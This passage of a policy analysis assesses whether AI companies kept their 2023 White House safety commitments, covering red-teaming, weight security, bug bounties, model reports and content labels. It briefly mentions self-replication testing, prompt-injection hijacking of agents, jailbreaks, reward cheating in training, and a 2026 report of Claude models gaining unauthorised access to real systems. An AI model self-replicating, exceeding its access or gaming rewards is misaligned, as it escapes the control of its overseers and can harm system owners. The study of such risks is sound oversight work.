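Most of the gaps are in tool use and self-replication, the two subjects furthest from ordinary product testing. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to stop it from insulting customers or giving criminals advice, but much less reason to find out whether the model could copy itself to another server. This part of the promise did ask for something new, at least from Meta, so the claim that the testing clause merely described existing practice is too strong. But most of the companies that had to change to keep this part left no public sign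 of having done so. The two that did cover the list had both worked with ARC on self-replication, and OpenAI had covered every heading before it signed, so this part of the promise can have led to little extra testing.

The scores understate what some companies did, because a zero means only that a company did not show enough. Apple and Adobe both reported internal red-teaming but got no point for it because they did not make clear which risks they had tested. Wang and colleagues also gave Amazon no point for external testing, citing a lack of relevant evidence, although elsewhere in the same study they note that Amazon reported using external red-teaming.

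Other points look generous. Anthropic got the point for full coverage on evidence that mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety but not tool use, while Google lost the same point for lacking tool-use tests. Cohere and Nvidia got their points for external testing solely because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, where members of the public attacked several companies' models. Taking part in one such event is much less than having a regime that draws on independent experts for every major release.

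The study reached its figure of two out of sixteen by applying the July wording of the risk list to every company, although the September 2023 signatories had accepted only the looser version. Under that version, Adobe could reasonably decide that an image generator is unlikely to copy itself. Two out of seven, which counts only the July signatories, is therefore the fairer figure.

Even for the original seven companies, it is debatable how much testing the commitment required. A year after the signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the view of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety efforts, that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test for it specifically, but said it did test whether models could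 carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication. That test is relevant, since a model that can't break into a computer is less able to spread. But it can't rule out self-replication, because a model could also copy itself to a server that it rented, and ARC had tested GPT-4 on tasks of roughly that kind. The White House text requires "significant attention" to self-replication and does not specify whether testing for a precursor is enough.

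Meta's other tests did become more thorough. In December 2023 it published a set of tests for whether language models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) presents them as helping to address risks outlined in the White House commitments. Companies seldom tie specific work to a promise like this. Still, Meta had tested Llama 2 for cyber risks before it signed the commitments, and a company that has made a public promise has good reason to cite it when announcing work it would have done anyway.

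The change is clearest in weapons testing. For the Llama 3 models of July 2024, Meta ran a controlled study in which teams of two spent six hours writing fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, look things up in hundreds of scientific papers and run code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model gave no significant advantage. This is a far better test than any weapons testing in the Llama 2 paper, which describes no method and reports hardly any results. Because the model had tools, it is also somewhat harsh to conclude that Meta had never examined the effects of tool use.

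Meta's account of the study doesn't show whether the promise caused the improvement. Meta was about to let anyone download a much stronger model, and it might have wanted evidence about weapons regardless of what it had told the White House.

OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. The company reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it launched GPT-4. In 2024, according to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, it rushed through internal testing of GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, in one week, and a whistleblower said "We basically failed at the process." The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because the six months included work other than testing. But the White House text sets no minimum time, so a company could cut its testing sharply and still keep the promise to test.

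### The Frontier Model Forum and sharing between companies

On 26 July 2023, five days after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of frontier models. They had promised to establish or join a forum of this kind, and Ee and O'Brien thought its launch made the promises more credible. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise but were not founders. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but Inflection was still not a member at the end of that year.

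Four competitors can hardly found a joint organisation in five days, so they had almost certainly planned it before they signed. The dates do not show whether they had settled on it before May, when the White House and the companies began negotiating the promises. If they had, the clause wrote down a plan they already had. If the idea came out of the talks, the White House deserves some credit for the Forum.

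A baseline taken on the day of signing misses any changes that companies had already made because they knew a promise was coming. This matters less for testing, because OpenAI had brought in outside experts the previous August and Anthropic's biology project also began before May.

The promises may also have helped the Forum by easing concerns about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Researchers had worried that it might stop AI companies from working together on safety, and Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement of information sharing could help. If so, the promise would have made a difference even to companies that already wanted a forum. But Ee and O'Brien raised this only as a possibility, and did not name any company that had held back for legal reasons.

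By the end of 2024 all sixteen signatories had joined a forum, mainly the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. Membership alone satisfied the clause, which does not require forum members to share anything about risks. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members exchanged sensitive information through the Consortium, so they scored sharing separately.

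| What Wang and colleagues looked for | Signatories with the point, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Membership of a forum | 16 |
| Information sharing with other companies | 9 |
| A forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Non-public information sharing with government | 2 |

Even the middle rows measure sharing only indirectly. Wang and colleagues gave all six members of the Frontier Model Forum the point for sharing with other companies because the Forum "facilitates" such sharing. They did not require evidence that any company had told another about a particular danger, and outsiders would rarely see such evidence. Meta claimed to have kept the promise by publishing information about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what a company had made public.

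In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This came twenty months after the promise, too late to count in the scores. It suggests that membership alone had not committed companies to regular sharing, so the points awarded for membership at the end of 2024 may have been too generous. The agreement goes further than anything the White House text required, and it is the development that best fits the heading "work toward information sharing". It is unknown whether the members would have signed it without the promise.

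### Whether the promises gave governments access to models

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared non-public information with the government. In 2024 each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The agreements let the institute examine the companies' models directly for risks. Anthropic was to provide new models before and after release.

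The White House promises probably did not lead to these agreements. The White House text has companies work toward sharing information with governments and "engage closely" with them as appropriate, but it contains nothing about letting a government test a model. The institute did not yet exist in July 2023, when the companies made the promises. All sixteen signatories had accepted a commitment on sharing information with governments, but by the end of 2024 only two had one of these agreements. At most, the promises made it easier for officials to ask for such agreements, which is roughly what Bruce Reed had hoped for.

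Britain had asked for access more directly. In June 2023, a month before the White House announcement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading companies also backed government testing of new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had thus promised access to Britain before they granted it to the United States. That earlier promise is a more plausible precedent for the American agreements than the White House text, which contained no request for access.

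But the British promise can't fully explain this either. Sunak's announcement included Google's AI laboratory, yet Wang and colleagues found no comparable arrangement between Google and the American government by the end of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had also let ARC test their models before either government announced a promise, and by July 2023 Anthropic was already briefing government on what its biology experts had found. The simplest explanation is that these two companies were unusually open to outside testers, and accepted government testers too once a government body was able to do the work.

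### Outside testing by late 2026

At least one leading company now routinely tests its models on some of the subjects on the 2023 list. In 2023 Anthropic described its work on biology as a trial of the method. Its summary of tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, reports assessments of the model's capacity to act on its own and of chemical and biological misuse. Based on these assessments, Anthropic gave the model the same protections against such misuse as Claude Opus 5. The assessments are Anthropic's own, of its own product, and they do not show how much outsiders contributed.

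Chris Painter of METR, the organisation that ARC Evals became, told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." The voluntary texts still do not provide for them. The heavily qualified promise in the Paris Call of November 2026 still lets a company decide which outsiders see a model, which version they get and how long they have. The White House text also left these points open.

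Companies also turn to outsiders after something has gone wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It began its own analysis and planned to work with METR on an independent review. The incidents combined two subjects on the 2023 list, hacking and models' ability to act on other systems. Such a review can establish what happened and improve later tests, but the White House promise was about expert testing before a model's release.

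## Protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws

Companies have commercial reasons to stop anyone from copying their unreleased models, but outsiders can hardly check how well they do it, which makes it difficult to find out what companies were doing to protect weights in July 2023. Paying outsiders to report flaws costs little by comparison and is easier to check, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports. More is on record about the rewards companies offered at that time, though it is harder to tell which flaws a company would pay for than whether it offered rewards at all.

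The White House clause on weights covers limited access, secure storage and a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who copies a model for a competitor. The Hiroshima code is broader in one respect, since its examples of what to secure include algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights.

### Whether companies would have protected their weights anyway

A sensible company would guard its model weights even if it had never promised a government to do so, because they are expensive to produce and a thief could use them for very little money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per roughly 750 words.

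Three of the seven companies nevertheless had serious security failures in the months before they signed. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology's design from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had not alerted the FBI or other law enforcement.

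Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, four months before the company promised to protect unreleased weights. Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024, four months before the company signed the Seoul commitments. RAND cites news reports about Meta and Mistral and counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

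Microsoft's failure is the most awkward for the White House text, which ties a company's insider-threat programme to the protection it gives its most valuable secrets. The week before the signing, Microsoft was dealing with a Chinese government hack of American officials' emails. The hackers had apparently obtained a private key for authenticating emails, which the New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser called one of the company's most closely guarded pieces of code.

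The incidents show that companies can want to protect their intellectual property and still fail to do so. They don't prove that the companies were careless with weights, since OpenAI's most important systems were not breached and a leak can happen without a break-in.

A developer may also have too little incentive to protect its model if most of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $100 million in lost business and everyone else $1 billion, because criminals or a hostile state would use the model without safeguards. Suppose also that a $20 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure would save the developer $10 million on average, so a developer that counts only its own losses wouldn't pay for it, even though it would save society as a whole $110 million.

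RAND makes the same point without the numbers. It argues that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, but that the public interest is another reason to do so, and that sufficient security would need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". To describe the gap, its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five levels of security, each by the attackers it could probably stop.

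| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | Some measures that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, best-effort encryption of weights |
| 2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
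| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND describes level 2 as mostly security fundamentals and the latest industry best practices. It warns that this level doesn't address insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system protected this way. Limited access and secure storage exist in some form at level 1, but insider-threat programmes come in only at level 3. Of the three things that companies promised the White House, the insider-threat programme was therefore the most likely to be new.

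The wording on access was also loose. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access, for example to a few dozen. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it fits either view, because the company decides which jobs require it.

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5, the top of its scale, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. "Appropriately secure" could not reasonably have required a company to reach that level in 2023. Commercial interest alone would not protect the weights against a determined state, but the White House text did not call for that protection either. The intellectual-property argument is therefore a fairly good reason to think that the clause added little, even though it does not show that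 the weights were safe.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels beyond weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They are also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal discussions took information of this kind, which the White House clause on weights does not cover.

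The 2026 study says that its measures for the lower levels resemble practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That is cautious wording for basic security at some of the world's most valuable companies, several of which had promised the White House three years earlier that they would invest in it. The study adds that the top two levels would require large changes to how companies work and might require government help.

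### What the companies disclosed about their security

Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of each of the three measures by the end of 2024 and found the following for the companies that signed in July 2023.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
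| Inflection | No | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

Eight of the nine companies that joined later scored zero. The ninth, Palantir, got all three points by default because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and the published version still contains both. Palantir's score almost certainly explains the difference. The study scored sixteen companies on three measures, for 48 possible points. The companies earned 11 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three and 8 (17%) without them. The lower figure is better because Palantir's points don't reflect any security measure. It also fits the study's list of eleven companies with no points, which includes Palantir. The other eight points all went to the July 2023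 signatories, who averaged 38%.

Even 38% is low, but a company may have missed a point only because it didn't disclose what it does. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but got no points because they did not clearly say that they use such measures for their own models. Inflection restricted access to its data and code but didn't mention weights. Anthropic lost the point for limited access because its documents describe tools for managing access without specifically applying them to weights. It has an insider-risk programme, though, so it probably doesn't let all its staff copy its models.

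Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about their defences, since a detailed description would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something about each measure, so the others could probably say more. They are right where basic facts are concerned. Confirming that a company has an insider-threat programme gives a thief very little help, so the need for secrecy is a weaker reason for disclosing nothing than for leaving out details.

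In a 2023 document, Meta said it intended to implement insider-threat detection, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so. If Meta had no such programme for its models when it signed, the clause was a new demand. It was a modest demand, however, because the promise protects weights only until they are published, and Meta publishes the weights of its main models.

The study found evidence of an insider-threat programme only at Anthropic. That evidence comes from the safety framework Anthropic published in September 2023, two months after signing, and doesn't show when the programme began. Most of the other documents behind the scores date from 2023 or later, and none shows what a company was doing on 21 July. The promise may therefore have led several companies to tighten their security, but it is equally possible that it changed nothing.

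### Which flaws companies would pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's products, usually software errors that a hacker could exploit. RAND's level 2 includes such bounties as ordinary good practice. An AI model can also fail without a software error, for example by giving a user instructions for a weapon, and a bounty for software bugs doesn't necessarily cover that kind of failure.

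OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme on 11 April 2023, three months before the White House announcement, and offered between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). The rules quoted by TechTarget excluded rewards for reports about what the models said, unless the problem also had a security effect that someone could directly verify. According to the rules, model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs.

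The White House text allowed this position. It mentions "unsafe behaviors" only for new schemes, not for companies' existing bounty programmes. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise with the programme it had launched in April and still refuse to pay for reports of unsafe answers.

Among the other companies, Google and Meta already ran general bounty programmes and only had to extend them to AI. Inflection started with no bounty programme, then reported a closed pilot in its reply to the British government before the November 2023 safety summit. The table shows what Wang and colleagues found for each July signatory, with the dates of the documents they cite.

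| Company | Scheme | Date of document | Unsafe model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Existing programme, includes generative AI | 2025 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Invitation-only bounty for model safety issues | 2024 | Covered |
| Google | Existing programme, extended to attacks specific to generative AI | 2023 | Partly covered |
| Inflection | Closed pilot for security researchers | 2023 | Unclear |
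| Meta | Existing privacy and security programme, includes language models | Undated | No sign of it |
| Microsoft | New AI bounty, later one for its Copilot assistant | 2023 and 2025 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Bounty for its systems | 2023 | Excluded by the 2023 rules |

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for expanding its bounty to "model issues", which seems inconsistent with those rules. The rules may have changed before the end of 2024, but the study cites a document from 2023.

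The average score for this commitment was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The average makes compliance look worse than it was, because Wang and colleagues gave one point for setting up a new scheme and another for adding AI to an existing one, while the White House text required only one or the other. A company that did exactly what it had promised could score 50%. Half of the sixteen companies met the text's terms. They were the seven July signatories and Adobe, which had extended its bounty to its image generator Firefly by 2024.

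The eight companies with no points all signed later, and several of them might have earned a point by adding a sentence or two to their published rules. Salesforce and Palantir had bounty programmes but did not say that these covered AI. Apple, which had signed only five months before the end of the study, had extended its bounty to the cloud system that processes AI requests but not to the AI itself. Cohere ran an invitation-only programme and disclosed too little about it to earn a point.

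This counts against the claim that the commitments were a lowest common denominator. Half of the signatories failed to show that they had met the bounty clause, which would not have happened if all of them had already met it or could be relied on to meet it because it cost so little. They are unlikely to have kept their bounties secret, since a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. The clause asked Inflection and most of the later signatories for something new. Inflection acted on it, but most of the others apparently did not.

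The clause on weights may have involved more work, because an insider-threat programme is a much bigger undertaking than a bounty. But Meta is the only company whose statements suggest that it had to build such a programme, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. There is stronger public evidence that the bounty clause changed what the smallest of the seven companies did.

### Paying for unsafe behaviour

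Most bounties covering model behaviour came after the signing. Google extended its programme later in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic broadened its own to universal jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. This was more than the White House text required, since an ordinary software bounty would have met the commitment.

OpenAI partly reversed its position in March 2026, when it announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Much of the program concerns agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A researcher can claim a reward for showing that text planted by an attacker can hijack someone's agent and make it leak private data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI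 can take specific steps to fix them. These conditions partly address OpenAI's 2023 objection, because a failure that researchers can reproduce and engineers can fix is much more like an ordinary bug.

The public programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, including one on biological risks in its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but researchers must apply to take part. Someone who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen therefore has no standing public offer of a reward, although biological weapons were among the dangers companies promised in 2023 to test for.

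A reward is also of limited use to a researcher who fears a lawsuit. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that company policies can discourage outside testing when they don't protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Microsoft's Copilot bounty includes such protection, but the White House commitments did not include it.

The 2026 programme came 32 months after the White House promise, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. OpenAI's products had changed a great deal by then. In 2023 an unsafe answer from ChatGPT was mostly text on a screen, but a hijacked agent can send a customer's data to a thief. That risk gave OpenAI a commercial reason to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour, whether or not it had promised anything.

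## Public reports on models and labels on AI-made media

The sixth White House commitment is easier to judge than those on testing and security because anyone can check whether a company has published a report on its newest model. The White House text requires each report to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and adversarial tests. The commitment's heading also lists the model's capabilities and the uses for which it is and is not suitable. Under the testing commitment, companies also promised to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. They did not promise to disclose their training data, computing power or energy use.

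### What companies published before they promised to

Developers had been writing such reports for several years. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of AI documentation, uses as its baseline a 2019 proposal for "model cards", short documents that accompany a model and explain what it is for and how well it works. The proposal came from Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google. By 2023 the leading developers were publishing much longer documents, some called system cards.

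Four of the seven July signatories had released a report of this kind in the months before they signed: OpenAI on GPT-4, Google on PaLM 2, Anthropic on Claude 2 and Meta on Llama 2. For these four, the promise to publish reports mostly codified what they were already doing.

Their reports had gaps, though. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, none of which the White House text covers. The text does cover what Meta and Anthropic left out. Meta gave its weapons tests half a sentence, and Anthropic described its biology work publicly only after signing. Results on dangerous abilities were therefore the part of a report most likely to be new, but companies could withhold them if they thought publication irresponsible.

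The best early evidence on the other companies is a scoring exercise published three months after the July signing. It suggests that Amazon and Inflection lagged on disclosure in general.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that companies can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to measure how much developers disclose about such models and whether they become more or less open over time. It uses 100 yes-or-no questions: 32 about the resources used to build a model, such as data and labour, 33 about the model itself, and 35 about its distribution and use.

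For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information on ten developers. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and the companies had two weeks to contest the results. The average score was 37 out of 100. Amazon scored 12, and Inflection also scored well below average.

The table gives the scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions so far. Of these, only AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not sign the White House commitments.

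| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The five signatories averaged 38 in 2023, about 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025. Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes the researchers made to their method between editions, so the averages are not reliable evidence that the companies became more open after the promise and then less so.

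*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit their own answers. Fourteen did, and the average score rose by 21 points to 58. About two-thirds of that rise, 14.2 points, came from information that companies first disclosed when researchers asked them for specific facts. The cause of the remaining third is uncertain, because companies could point to public documents that a search might have missed, and the list of companies had changed.

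The 2025 edition is even harder to compare with the earlier ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine questions unchanged, added 55 new ones, and derived the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. Several questions became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but it now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Only seven companies submitted answers. The researchers gathered the information on six others, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent.

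The average fell 17 points to about 41, partly because companies stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, for instance, gave the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and that fewer companies described the stages of their training than in earlier years. Because the method also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from companies disclosing less.

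The index also scores developers that never made the White House promises, which gives a rough comparison group. One of them, AI21 Labs, gained 50 points between the first two editions, more than any signatory that appeared in both. The three highest scorers in 2024 were all from this group. They were AI21 Labs, the German company Aleph Alpha, and a joint entry by BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The promises are unlikely to explain a rise that was at least as large among developers who never made them. But these developers differ from Google or OpenAI in size and customers, so their scores don't prove that the promises had no effect.

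Most of the 100 questions cover matters that the White House text leaves out, so a company could keep its promise and still score badly. The questions about risk match the text more closely. In 2025, twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. That standard is somewhat stricter than the White House promise, which sets no deadline.

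Mistral and xAI, which first promised public reporting at Seoul, did worse. In the 2025 index, neither earned any of the five points for disclosure about risk, and both finished in the bottom three overall. More than a year after they signed, their reporting was still far below the common standard that defenders of the pledges had hoped would improve such companies.

### What the reports contained at the end of 2024

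Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on the reporting promise, using seven indicators taken from its text. The average score was 64%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 76%, and the nine later ones averaged 56%.

Every company reported its model's capabilities, and all but Apple listed prohibited uses. But only five of the sixteen got the point for safety evaluations, and only seven got it for effects on society. The table shows the five indicators on which the July signatories differed.

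| Company | Limitations | Suitable uses | Safety evaluations | Effects on society | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflection | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

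Commercial interest explains much of this pattern. A company that publishes impressive test results is advertising its product, and one that forbids certain uses has a better defence if a customer causes harm. But Wan and colleagues point out that publishing what might go wrong could make lawsuits more likely. The promise therefore added little on capabilities and forbidden uses. It asked for more on safety tests and effects on society, but most companies did not show that they had done this.

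Amazon is the best candidate for a company that changed because of its promise. It had the lowest score in the 2023 index, yet by the end of 2024 it met six of the seven reporting indicators. However, Amazon was also expanding its AI business, and customers who build products on a model want documentation. AI21 Labs improved as much without making the promise.

OpenAI's two missing points are odd, because its 2023 report on GPT-4, published before it promised anything, described limitations at length, including the model's tendency to make up facts. The study scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, so OpenAI may have reported less about a newer model than it had about GPT-4. The scorers may also have applied a strict standard. Scoring one model per company can't establish whether a company kept its promise to report on every significant release.

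### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing reports of 2025

Google had a good record on reporting when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as ahead of its competitors "by meaningful margins" but did not publish a model card at release. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the omission with the White House and Seoul promises and reported critics' view that Google had broken them. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

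Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the company launched the production version, according to TIME. But a few days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The report then came out in stages.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published or disclosed |
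|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, with no safety report |
| 16 April | A short model card, with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with specific evaluations, mentioning outside testers but not naming them |
| Late June | A longer technical report |
| 29 August | The names of some outside testers, in a reply to TIME |

The April update reported significant improvements in areas including hacking, though Google did not yet judge them dangerous. The White House promise was meant to bring out findings like these, but the public got them more than a month after the model's release.

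On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised and published the letter. One signatory, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

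Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers. But it told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release, so Google could not have used the institute's tests when deciding to release it.

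Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the clause. Neither the White House text nor AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments sets a deadline for a model report, so publishing one late does not clearly break either promise. Google also said that it had assessed the model's risks before release, as the first Seoul commitment requires. PauseAI partly conceded this in its background paper for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which argued that the late report broke only the spirit of that commitment.

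PauseAI's better argument concerns the eighth Seoul commitment, in which companies promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models' risks. The group called Google's silence about government testers an explicit violation. Google avoided the question when Fortune asked in April and gave a proper answer only in August. Refusing to answer for almost five months is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain. Still, the commitment sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model, so "explicit" is too strong.

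Other companies also had delays or gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it as thin. TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI UK's director said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London.

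OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for another model, GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. It was unclear whether the White House promises covered GPT-4.1. If their threshold stayed at the July 2023 frontier, the model was almost certainly in scope, because it was stronger than GPT-4, but if the threshold moved with the industry, OpenAI had a reasonable case. The Seoul definition also favoured OpenAI, because it leaves out models behind the frontier.

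A promise to continue an existing practice can become demanding later, even if it requires nothing new when it is made. Google and OpenAI had both published reports before July 2023, and both fell behind on them when they were in a hurry to release a product. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed competition, telling Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first.

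The promises did not prevent the delays, but they gave critics specific wording to quote. Google identified some of its testers only after 60 politicians accused it of breaking a commitment it had signed. That is a small result, and the press might have obtained the names anyway.

### Reporting by late 2026

By the end of 2025, the best reports were far more detailed than anything from 2023. The *AI Transparency Atlas* review found that, of the five reports it compared, OpenAI's on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety section, with red-teaming by several outside organisations and tests for biological risk, hacking and deception. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on how the whole system behaved, including whether the model cheated to earn rewards in training. Most developers reported much less. Across 100 model cards, more than 90% covered the technical categories, but fewer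 than half covered many of the categories most important for safety.

The White House promise requires a report only for a significant new release, but companies also change models after they release them. *Silent Updates* (August 2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose these later changes. They averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8. An accurate safety report can therefore be out of date a few months later without the company breaking any promise.

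Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. The White House and Seoul texts set no such deadline. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of AI rules and related cases, reproduces the legislature's reasoning. Lawmakers accepted that the major developers had made it industry practice to publish safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The voluntary practice helped shape the law, and its uneven results were one reason lawmakers passed it.

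### Which companies were already working on labels

The fifth White House commitment concerns labels that help people recognise AI-made pictures and sound. A company can attach a signed record to a file that states which tool made the file and how people later edited it. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A company can also hide a watermark in the content, as a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. A screenshot of a picture doesn't keep the picture's C2PA record. A watermark can survive more editing, but usually only the company that made it has the software to read it.

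Eight of the sixteen signatories were making images or sound with AI by the end of 2024. Most of them had begun some work on labels before they signed.

| Company | Before signing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Co-founded C2PA in 2021; labelled images from its Firefly generator from March 2023 | Continued |
| Amazon | Not established | Invisible watermark in its Titan image generator, November 2023 |
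| Apple | Not established | No qualifying label found by the end of 2024 |
| Google | Announced in May 2023 that its AI images would carry a marker in the file | SynthID watermark, August 2023 |
| Meta | Published research on watermarking in March 2023 | Invisible watermark for its image generator announced, December 2023 |
| Microsoft | Co-founded C2PA in 2021; announced labels for its image tools in May 2023 | Labels on Bing's AI images announced, September 2023 |
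| OpenAI | Coloured squares in the corner of DALL-E 2 images, 2022 | C2PA records on DALL-E 3 images, February 2024 |
| Stability AI | Watermarking code released with Stable Diffusion, 2022 | No qualifying label for audio found by the end of 2024 |

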